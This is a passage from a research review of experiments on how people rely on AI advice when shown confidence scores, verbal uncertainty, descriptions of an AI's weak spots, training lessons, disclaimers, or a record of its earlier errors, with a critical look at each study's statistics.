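On the visual puzzles, students who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% of errors, against 16.2% for students who saw a written explanation. But each student saw only four wrong answers, so the comparison is between about 30 recoveries and 13, each out of 80. The test across all four groups with AI support fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, and one model's errors may have been easier to spot. The groups with AI support did not differ significantly in final accuracy.

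Students who saw probabilities were right 60.5% of the time, about what they would have achieved by following the AI on every puzzle. Cohen and colleagues then applied a simple rule to the same data, using the AI's answer when its probability was well above that of the AI's second choice and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy rose to 69.5%. They did not test the rule on new participants, so that figure may be optimistic, but it suggests that the probabilities contained information the students did not use. The students rejected 24% of the AI's right answers, while the rule rejected only 5% and still corrected 31% of the AI's errors.

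On the LSAT questions, written explanations from the language model clearly worked best. Students who saw them followed more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, and their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with the AI's 60%. Showing probabilities was no better than showing the answer alone. The model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so students could learn little from the probabilities about which answers to doubt.

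The two tasks differed in question type, AI models, explanations and probabilities, so the studies cannot show why the results diverged. One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an explanation of the answer, so a reader can compare each step with the text and notice a gap. This is much harder when the explanation describes shapes in a grid.

Medical advice is also hard to check by reading an explanation. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students 15 cases each and asked them to divide 100 percentage points among five possible drugs. The students then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right in 73% of cases, and could revise their numbers. Some saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another.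 Half of each group also saw an explanation. The table shows the average final probability that students gave the correct drug.

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Single recommendation and explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

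Without explanations, showing students the AI's probabilities made them more cautious in general, which reduced both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from right advice. The benefit fell less per answer than the harm did, but the AI was right about three times as often as it was wrong, so the two effects almost cancelled out. Some of the reduction in harm may also have come from students seeing the AI's second choice, which was sometimes the correct drug.

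Explanations had the opposite effect, making students follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. This helped overall because the AI was usually right. Among students shown probabilities, however, explanations removed most of the protection against wrong advice, lowering the figure from 18.2% to 11.6%.

Khanna and colleagues also argue that probabilities make explanations more harmful, because explanations lowered students' performance on wrong advice by 6.6 points when shown with probabilities and by 3.1 points when shown with a single recommendation. The evidence for this is weak, since the standard errors of the two estimates are 2.4 and 2.1 points and the difference between them could easily be chance. Among students who saw explanations, those who also saw probabilities still did better on wrong advice than those who did not. It would be hard to justify removing the probabilities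 based on these figures, at least where wrong advice is the main danger.

### Confidence in words

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, if at all. Words are natural in conversation, but the same phrase can suggest different probabilities to different people. Numbers have a similar problem. Fregosi and colleagues note that some earlier studies treated 75% as high confidence and others treated it as medium.

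*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by various phrases. The share was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The published figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the gap between the extremes is too large for that. Almost any open admission of doubt brought reliance close to zero, which is too low if such answers are still right half the time.

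The effect of expressed uncertainty on users' decisions depends on which answers include it. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the search engine's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

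Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be right, and compared those judgements with the model's own probabilities. The probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, depending on the model. The judgements of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUROC of only about 0.6, so the explanations conveyed little of the models' useful information about their likely errors.

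In other groups, the researchers had the models say they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", in answers of different lengths. People adjusted their judgements to the wording as intended. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's actual confidence. In this subset, people's judgements were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than in the groups with ordinary explanations.

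As in the experiment with census data, better judgements of the AI did not lead to better answers: participants who answered multiple-choice questions with the model's help were no more accurate when its wording matched its confidence. They did not know enough to improve on the model's answers. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning would help these users mainly by prompting them to look the answer up or ask someone else.

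None of these experiments gave one group a number and another group a phrase for the same estimate, so they do not settle which format is better. Numbers allow finer distinctions if the estimate is good enough to justify them. A disadvantage of words is that a language model produces them whether or not they reflect any estimate, and a reader cannot tell the difference.

### Advice with no sign of doubt

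Users also have their own sense of how much they know. In the first study by Cohen and colleagues, students whose answer conflicted with the AI's adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, but only 36% of the time when they were most confident. Users who know they are unsure can treat that as a reason to accept advice or to hold off on answering.

In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people declined to answer far less often when they had AI advice. In the first two experiments, people without an AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult one declined 6% and 3%. The effect also occurred when the AI's answer appeared without people asking for it. They declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for those who saw no advice.

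Paying participants for accuracy reduced the effect but did not remove it. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. With a reminder of these terms beside every question, people who could consult the AI did so less often (for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3) and got more answers right (16% instead of 11%). They also declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, but paid participants without an AI declined 41%.

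Most experiments on confidence levels would miss this effect because participants have to pick one of the options. If an AI expresses low confidence and the user doesn't know the answer either, the best response may be to wait until someone has checked, which these experiments don't allow. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that signals when it might be wrong, so it is unknown whether such a signal would make people more willing to admit their own doubts. Their AI was also almost always wrong, and people may behave differently with one that is usually right.

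### What fixed error rates leave out

In most of these experiments the AI was wrong on between a quarter and a half of the questions, because researchers need enough errors to measure how people respond to them. Warnings are therefore correct unusually often. In the earlier example, a predictor that flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones was correct in only 6.6% of its warnings when the AI was wrong 1% of the time. At the 40% error rate in the main studies by Cohen and colleagues, 82% of its warnings would be correct. People who heed warnings over 10 or 40 questions in a laboratory might learn to ignore them after a month of false alarms.

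The AI's error rate also stays the same throughout, or changes only because the researchers arranged the questions that way. A real system may become more accurate after an update or less accurate on unfamiliar cases, and its confidence scores may no longer match its accuracy. An experiment with a fixed error rate cannot show whether users would notice. A half-hour session also reveals little about the lasting damage to trust from a high-confidence error.

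Participants usually have no way to check an answer. Steyvers and colleagues told people who judged trivia answers not to look them up, and Zhang and colleagues let participants choose only between their own guess and the AI's. A low score can then only send people back to their own judgement, which is often worse than the AI's. By contrast, a pharmacist who sees a doubtful drug recommendation can consult a reference book or phone the doctor. These experiments may therefore understate how much a confidence level can help users who have the time and means to check.

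Participants also cannot stop using the AI, so these experiments don't measure whether they would. Showing a confidence level might be worthwhile even if it made people slightly worse at choosing which answers to follow, as long as it kept them from abandoning a good system after its first mistake. But telling users "I'm not sure" might also drive some of them away.

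## Experiments that tell users where and why the AI goes wrong

A description of an AI system's weaknesses identifies the kinds of cases it handles poorly, such as blurred photographs or questions about tax law, and may also include the reason for the errors. Such a description might keep users from concluding, after one visible mistake, that the system is unreliable everywhere.

### A reason for errors raised trust in good and bad aids

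Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested this idea in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. Students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US army base, and said whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also judged each slide. The researchers measured reliance by having students choose between their own answers and the aid's. Some students had an aid that was more accurate than they were, and others had a less accurate one.

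Students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. In the third study, some students also learned why the aid might err. For example, someone who knows that a detector responds to human-like shapes can understand how a shadow might fool it. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, and the effect was about the same for superior and inferior aids.

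Explaining why an aid might err reduced students' disuse of good aids after visible errors, which directly supports warning users about failure. But the same explanation led students to rely on aids that performed worse than the students themselves. A reason can make an error seem understandable without showing how common such errors are. For example, a passenger who knows that fog delays flights still doesn't know how many of an airline's flights are late.

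A student who knew about shadows could also have used that knowledge to reject the aid's verdict on particular slides, but choosing between their own answers and the aid's gave students little opportunity to do this. The study therefore shows that explaining why an aid errs can keep people using it, but not that it helps them spot its errors.

Results might also depend on whether participants answer before or after seeing the AI's advice. People who see the advice first might follow it too readily, while people who have already answered might be reluctant to change their minds. An explanation that increases reliance could then look helpful when participants answer first and harmful when they see the advice first.

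### Accuracy on similar cases

In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues tried to give users more specific information. They first trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Its predictions were correct for 80% of the people in the test data.

They then trained a single decision tree to predict whether the forest's answer was right. A decision tree sorts cases into groups of similar ones through a series of simple questions, such as whether someone works more than 50 hours a week. If the forest is right for 33 of the 40 people in a group, its accuracy for that group is 82.5%.

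The forest made few errors on its training data, so the researchers balanced the data to give the tree equal numbers of right and wrong answers to learn from. The best tree they could build was 66% accurate. This is better than chance but weak, since always guessing that the forest is right would be 80% accurate on ordinary cases.

In principle, the tree could show users which features lead to errors. But it had 517 nodes, and the researchers decided that even the path to a single group would be too much information. Participants instead saw the forest's accuracy "for similar individuals" next to its overall accuracy of 80%. They didn't see why it made errors, so the accuracy figure for similar individuals was much like a confidence score.

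The experiment had 272 participants in five groups. Each participant judged 10 people for practice and then another 40, and learned after every decision whether it was right.

| What participants saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and a statement that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| AI's answer and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

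Behzad and colleagues conclude that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article on medical AI by members of the same team, contradicts this. It draws on the same kind of five-way comparison with 272 participants, but reports that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions.

The results fit the later article better. Participants who knew the overall accuracy did only 1.6 percentage points better than those with no AI, which was not a statistically significant difference. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, since the standard error was 1.7 points. Participants may also have learned little from being told the overall accuracy, because they could learn how often the AI was right from the feedback.

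The last two groups did significantly better than the group with no AI, but they gained just 3.5 and 2.5 points over people who saw only the AI's answer, or about one extra correct decision in every 30 to 40. Judging by the published standard errors, the first gain is borderline significant and the second could easily be due to chance.

The changes in how often people followed the AI are more revealing. The researchers chose the 40 cases so that the AI was wrong on eight. On four of these, the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were both below 80%, which served as a warning. On the other four, both were above 80%, so the errors were unflagged. The table shows how each kind of information changed the odds of following the AI, compared with seeing its answer alone. (Odds are the chance of following divided by the chance of not following, so doubling the odds would raise an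 80% rate of following to 89%.)

| Information | AI right | AI wrong, flagged | AI wrong, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | +32% | +38% (not significant) | +31% (not significant) |
| Confidence score | +106% | −39% | +179% |
| Accuracy for similar people | +123% | −45% | +88% |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy seems to have made them follow it somewhat more in general. The two signals that varied from case to case helped people accept right answers and reject flagged errors, but also made them more likely to accept unflagged errors.

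In the 2025 results, information about similar cases was harmful when the AI was wrong but confident, at least compared with seeing the AI's answer alone. Gurney and colleagues nevertheless write in the 2026 article that this information was especially valuable in those situations. At best, it may have done less harm than a confidence score, but Behzad and colleagues acknowledge that the difference was not significant.

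The later article also notes that participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI better. It suggests that people learn when to rely on a system through exposure rather than explanation. The 2025 experiment can't show this, because every group judged the same number of cases. Participants' decisions may have improved simply because they used the number on the screen.

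### Descriptions of particular weak spots

In the experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), participants saw short statements about the kinds of case on which an AI did badly. One example of these *behaviour descriptions* is a message that the model is 20% accurate for this type of case.

The researchers recruited 225 people for three tasks. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with descriptions. The researchers told everyone who saw the answers that the AI was 90% accurate, but they had written the answers themselves, and only 22 of the 30 were correct: 19 of 20 on ordinary cases, two of five in one weak spot, and one of five in another. The descriptions appeared only beside the ten cases in the weak spots.

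| Task | First weak spot | Second weak spot |
|---|---|---|
| Tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Label satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Identify birds | Two kinds of wren | Two kinds of woodpecker |

On the reviews, people who saw the AI's answers with descriptions were about 14 points more accurate than people without an AI. On the birds, they were about 8 points more accurate. They did not do significantly better than people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. On the satellite images, people working alone were right about 90% of the time, and neither form of help made a significant difference.

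The descriptions were meant to help people correct the AI in its weak spots, but they clearly did so in only one of the six, the woodpeckers. People without an AI could tell the two species apart fairly well. Those who saw the AI's answers without descriptions did worse, apparently because they trusted its wrong labels. Adding the description brought performance back to about the level of people with no AI, so it mainly undid the harm from the AI's advice.

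In the fake review task, the descriptions contained useful information that participants do not seem to have used. Each review had only two possible answers, so users could benefit from an AI that was right 20% of the time by doing the opposite of what it recommended. Doing so on all ten reviews covered by the descriptions would have produced seven right answers, compared with three from following the AI. But participants did not improve significantly on these reviews. They may have taken "20% accurate" as a reason to ignore the AI and rely on their own judgement, which was right only 56% of the time on this task. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions gave people too little to act on. The bird descriptions were more helpful in this respect, because users who are told that the AI confuses two species also learn which alternative to consider.

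People also seemed to rely more on the AI for cases that had no description. This was sensible here, since the AI was right on 95% of them, but it could be dangerous if developers missed a weak spot. The evidence is tentative because the published tests found no significant difference on these cases between people who saw descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers.

The descriptions didn't change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. This is some evidence that a description can change reliance without changing trust, although groups of 25 are too small to rule out modest changes in either.

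Some benefits of the descriptions may appear only with practice. On the reviews, people with descriptions started at about the same accuracy as those who saw only the AI's answers, but pulled ahead over the session. People can also discover weak spots without descriptions. One participant who saw none noticed that the AI usually got the main type of bird right but could get the species wrong, a more general rule than either description gave.

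Cabrera and colleagues draw on earlier research to derive three principles for writing such descriptions. The descriptions should help users decide whether and how to override the AI, be simple enough to remember, and cover only weaknesses that are common or serious. The last principle is meant to keep users from ignoring the descriptions because there are too many.

### Teaching users before they start

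Another approach is to teach people about an AI's weaknesses before they use it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, designed a course of short lessons for people who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. Each lesson had four steps:

1. Answer a question or let the AI answer it.
2. See the right answer and the AI's answer.
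3. See two contrasting examples and the words that are typical of similar questions.
4. Write down a rule about when to rely on the AI.

An algorithm chooses the lessons one at a time, picking whichever should reduce the learner's errors most. Mozannar and colleagues prove that the chosen lessons achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the error reduction from the best possible set of the same size. The proof assumes that learners apply each lesson only to cases where its advice is right.

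The algorithm also needs information about where people make errors. In one simulation, learners initially relied too much on the AI, and their accuracy was 16.7 points below that of someone who always chose the better decision-maker, human or AI. Thirty lessons reduced this gap to 6.4 points when the algorithm had full information about the learner, but only to 13.5 points when it lacked the learner's own error rates.

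The researchers then tested the lessons on people, with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people took nine lessons and then faced 15 test questions, which they could answer themselves or leave to the AI without seeing its answer first. Another 50 took no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The table shows average scores out of 100, based on how many words an answer shared with the right one. The last two columns divide the people who took lessons by whether they wrote down the right rules.

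| | No lessons | Lessons | Right rules | Wrong rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 57.6 | 58.2 | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 57.6 | 67.6 | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 57.8 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 50.0 |

The lessons helped people recognise which questions to answer themselves, but not which to leave to the AI. The AI would have scored 46.7 on the whole test, so people who took lessons were only slightly better than chance at choosing when to use it. Overall, they did about as well as people without lessons, who had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers.

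Half of those who took lessons wrote down the right rules, such as that the AI was good at a particular topic. Others drew conclusions that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. One concluded that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about a narrower group, such as musicians. People with the right rules scored 9 points higher, but they may also have been more careful or better at the task. Even they often let the AI answer questions on topics where it was always wrong.

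A third group of 50 people studied examples in which the software highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer. Only 14 worked out the right rules. Highlights show how an AI reached an answer, but users still have to infer where it is likely to fail.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, wrote rules to tell users where an AI does better or worse than people. They recorded how people and an AI did on the same cases, and searched for groups of similar cases on which one of them usually did better. A language model then described each group. To make the description more precise, the method repeatedly gave the model similar cases from outside the group and atypical cases from inside it. For example, the description of one group of road images began as highways at night in various kinds of weather, and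 ended as clear, uncongested highways at night.

In the main experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images. People working alone were right 72% of the time, and the AI was right 78%. Lessons based on the automatic descriptions improved the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2%. In a second experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, which was right 69% of the time. The lessons had no effect, and recommendations about when to use the AI made performance worse when shown without the lessons.

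It is unclear how much of the improvement on traffic lights came from learning the AI's real weaknesses. The researchers also tested their method on simulated data with planted groups of cases that were hard for the AI or for people. The match between the planted groups and those the method found was only 0.02 for the road images and 0.17 for the multiple-choice questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who took the lessons also got extra practice with feedback, which may have helped them regardless of the descriptions.

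A description of an AI's accuracy can also be true but unusable. In the experiment, an information card listed the AI's accuracy as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none. Someone who can't tell whether a blurred image contains a traffic light doesn't know which figure applies.

### Practice at finding errors reduced useful reliance

People who learn by finding an AI's errors themselves may become too cautious. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They answered, saw the AI's advice with the most influential words highlighted, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on eight out of ten reviews. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did a "debugging" exercise in which they corrected the highlighting on eight other reviews, said whether the AI's advice was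 right, and received feedback. The exercise was meant to teach them that both the advice and the highlighting could be wrong.

| | Before the exercise | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

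The exercise did not improve appropriate reliance, as people accepted good advice less often afterwards and were no better at resisting bad advice. The researchers suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early discouraged people from relying on it. Switching fell most, from 39% to 29%, among those who saw the AI's errors first in the exercise, but the differences between the order groups were not significant. Tiredness may also have contributed, since the figures compare the same people before and after the exercise and sessions lasted 51 minutes on average.

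The AI was wrong on half of the reviews in the exercise, compared with a fifth in the main task. Training that concentrates on errors could easily make people underestimate the AI's accuracy, but this probably doesn't fully explain why participants' reliance fell. They estimated that the AI was right on about six out of ten reviews both before and after the exercise, when the true figure was eight. Their trust ratings did not change significantly either.

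### General warnings and training

A disclaimer is much easier to provide than a course. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which a common disclaimer, compared with no warning, did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

Some messages make people more cautious. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer law school admission questions or estimate quantities in pictures, with advice from a language model. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting on the words the model was least certain about, and some received advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three methods reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after wrongly following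 or rejecting the model's advice.

For the estimates, the researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The disclaimer and the highlighting both reduced how often people adopted the model's estimate almost completely, with a weight close to 1. This is an improvement only if the estimates they stopped adopting were worse than their own. Bo and colleagues warn that results from one task may not apply to another.

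*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the evidence on AI tools that organisations offer to people such as customers, patients and employees. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods it covered. Information about where an AI tends to fail looked more promising, but few researchers had tested it. The review overstates one result from those tests. It says that behaviour descriptions improved error detection across three domains, but Cabrera and colleagues found a clear improvement in only one weak spot, in one task.

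The review distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. A bank's customer might doubt what its chatbot says about a fee but use the answer anyway because phoning the bank would take too long. A disclaimer can at most make the customer sceptical. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, a message discrediting AI as a source reduced people's general trust in it, but not the influence of particular false claims that an AI had generated. Links to sources have worked better, probably because they make checking easier, while explanations alone can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

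Most of the experiments in the review measured reliance but not scepticism or checking, so it is often unclear why a message failed. Users may not have noticed it, may have decided checking was too much trouble, or may have checked without finding the error. There is also very little evidence from real organisations' tools. An organisation may undermine its own disclaimer by advertising the tool as reliable, and an experiment with an unbranded chatbot would not capture this.

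General training in AI does not fully protect people from bad advice either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of such training could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice. All of the physicians had taken the training, so the trial does not show whether it reduced the harm from the errors.

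### How much a true description can achieve

Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 40 of these errors are among 100 questions about tax law. A user who learns that the AI is right on only 60% of tax questions can avoid some errors by answering those questions in another way. If *n* is the number of questions in the weak spot, *h* the share on which the user acts on the description, *u* the user's accuracy on them and *a* the AI's, then

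errors avoided = *n* × *h* × (*u* − *a*).

A user who is right on 80% of tax questions and remembers the description half the time would avoid 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 errors, leaving 90. That gain would disappear if the user, reassured that the problem was tax law, stopped catching 10 of the 60 errors on other topics.

The formula helps explain why general warnings do so little. A disclaimer covers every question, so *n* is large, but *a* is then the AI's overall accuracy, which is often higher than the user's. In that case, acting on the warning would increase errors unless the user could check the AI's answers. The debugging exercise had a similar effect, because people became less willing to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were.

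A specific description helps only if the AI has a weak spot large enough to matter and simple enough to describe, which may be uncommon. Mozannar and colleagues used a simulated AI in the 2021 experiment partly because they had found only a few small areas of weakness in a leading question-answering model. Cabrera and colleagues also chose the AI's weak spots and wrote the errors themselves. The 66% accuracy of the decision tree built by Behzad and colleagues suggests that the errors of real systems can be hard to sort into simple groups. If errors are scattered, an estimate for each answer may be more useful than a description.

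The user must also recognise the weak spot and have a better answer available. The woodpecker description met both conditions because it appeared at the moment of decision, named the likely mistake, and concerned birds that people could tell apart. Explaining why the AI errs, as in the soldier experiment, could also help if the explanation pointed to something visible in the case, such as a shadow. Otherwise it may only make users more forgiving of the errors.

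Being more forgiving might still be valuable if users would otherwise abandon a good system. The later experiments provide little evidence on this, because they mostly measured how people used advice they were going to see anyway. Behzad and colleagues did ask participants what share of their bonus they would give up to keep receiving the AI's suggestions, as a rough measure of whether they would keep using it. Neither the confidence score nor the accuracy for similar people changed this share significantly. The statement of overall accuracy did, with low scorers on the task offering more, and high scorers less, than people who saw only the AI's answer.

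## Experiments on trust after errors, repeated warnings and model updates

Anyone who uses an AI system for long enough will see it make a mistake, with or without a warning. A failure signal is supposed to make that mistake less surprising. To test this, researchers need experiments in which people watch a system succeed and fail many times and then choose how far to rely on it.

### Seeing a better forecaster make mistakes

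*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react to a statistical model's errors. In the first, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They and the model each forecast how past students had ranked among their classmates, using facts such as test scores and work experience. Some participants first saw how accurate their own forecasts, the model's forecasts, or both were for 15 students. Another group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on 10 more students, which paid $1 for each forecast within 5 percentile points of the student's actual percentile.

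The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and 90–97% larger in two experiments on air travel from US states. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This held even for those who had seen the model beat the human forecaster, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. Seeing a human forecaster's errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

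After the first experiment, participants estimated how often each forecaster came within 5 points. The bottom row of the table is calculated from the average bonus each forecaster would have earned.

| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
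| Actual rate | 18% | 14% |

People who had seen the model's results still overestimated its accuracy, but by less than people who had seen nothing. They overestimated their own accuracy even more. A warning at the start might therefore have given people a more realistic view of the model and still discouraged them from using it, unless it also gave them a more realistic view of themselves. People who had seen both the model's results and their own rated the model as more accurate than themselves, but were still less likely to bet on it than people who had not seen its results.

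Dietvorst and colleagues did not test warnings. A failure signal is meant to let people use a model in general and overrule it on a few doubtful cases, but participants could not do this because they had to choose one forecaster for all 10 students.

In an experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, people supervised a technical system with help from an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid's failures affected their trust more than its correct recommendations did.

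### Errors on easy tasks

An error on a task that the user finds easy might damage trust more, because it suggests that the system lacks basic competence. In two older experiments that support this, people searched for targets with an automated aid. The first experiment compared errors only on easy trials with errors only on difficult ones, and the second compared errors on both with errors only on difficult ones. Errors on easy trials made people distrust the aid and disagree with it more on the difficult trials, where they needed it most, and their overall performance was worse. It made little difference whether the aid missed a target or reported one that was not there.

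Language models are likely to make such errors because there is often no level of difficulty below which they are reliable. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports a preregistered experiment in which 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of boxes to larger diagrams with forks. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

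The researchers then measured reliance by asking for bids. In each new task, participants could earn 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram from their instructions. They stated the most they would pay to use the tool, and the computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid it and used the tool. Otherwise they kept their money. Participants did best by bidding honestly, because the bid decided only whether they bought, not how much they paid. Someone who saw a 60% chance of success and did not mind risk would bid 30 cents.

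| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More errors lead to lower bids | Supported: average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors |
| Easy errors lower bids more than hard errors | Not supported: 23 cents against 25, a difference that could be chance |
| The effect of difficulty is larger after several errors than after one | Not supported |
| Three easy errors lower bids at least as much as five hard ones, give or take 5 cents | Supported |
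| One easy error lowers bids at least as much as three hard ones, give or take 5 cents | Narrowly missed |

The fourth result is weaker than it looks. Two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents on average, so the hypothesis could hold within a 5-cent margin even if difficulty had no effect.

Participants also seem to have undervalued the tool when it was good. If they had expected the success rates they had just seen and had not minded risk, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their actual bids were lower and fell by 6 cents, when a fall of 20 cents would have been reasonable. Some of the shortfall may be due to dislike of risk or doubts about their own ability to write the instructions.

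People's ratings of how useful AI would be to them did change slightly less favourably after easy errors than after hard ones, so easy errors may have affected trust without affecting reliance. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

One possible reason for the difference from the older experiments is that the tool's errors followed a simple pattern. A person who notices that it fails on short chains knows when to avoid it, however odd the weakness is. The researchers suggest that what matters is how clearly users can see where a tool fails. They propose an experiment in which some participants receive a description of the pattern. If they are right, a good description could undo some of the harm from errors on easy tasks, but nobody in the completed experiment received one.

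### Errors with and without a warning

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to test how users' trust changes when an AI's confidence scores are badly wrong. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. For each question, they judged whether the AI's answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned if they were correct. The researchers invented the facts behind the questions so that nobody could know or look up the answers.

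Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so low confidence was a good sign that an answer was wrong. One group saw only these normal answers. Another saw 10 normal answers, then five wrong answers with confidence of 70% to 100%, and then 45 more normal ones.

The group with normal answers saw about 18 errors, nearly all with a low score, and its bets rose over the session. People can evidently stay willing to bet on a system that often makes errors, as long as they can anticipate most of them. This is the most direct support so far for the idea that warnings protect trust, but no group saw the same errors without scores, so the experiment cannot show how much the scores contributed.

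The five confidently wrong answers reduced average bets from 7 cents to 5. Participants who saw them judged the answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the normal group, and earned 4.0 cents per question afterwards instead of 5.2.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. The table shows what participants earned after these errors, and how they bet and judged the answers after question 40.

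| Confident errors | Later earnings | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

After five confident errors and at least 25 normal answers, people could again use the scores to tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as the normal group, but they were still less confident acting on them and bet 1.5 cents less. The effect of a single confident error on bets could have been chance, and the irregular figures in the last column also suggest a fair amount of noise.

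Another group saw five correct answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. These answers reduced bets much less than the confident errors did, but earnings fell almost as far, to 4.2 cents per question. A developer who monitored only for lost trust could therefore miss much of the harm from an underconfident system.

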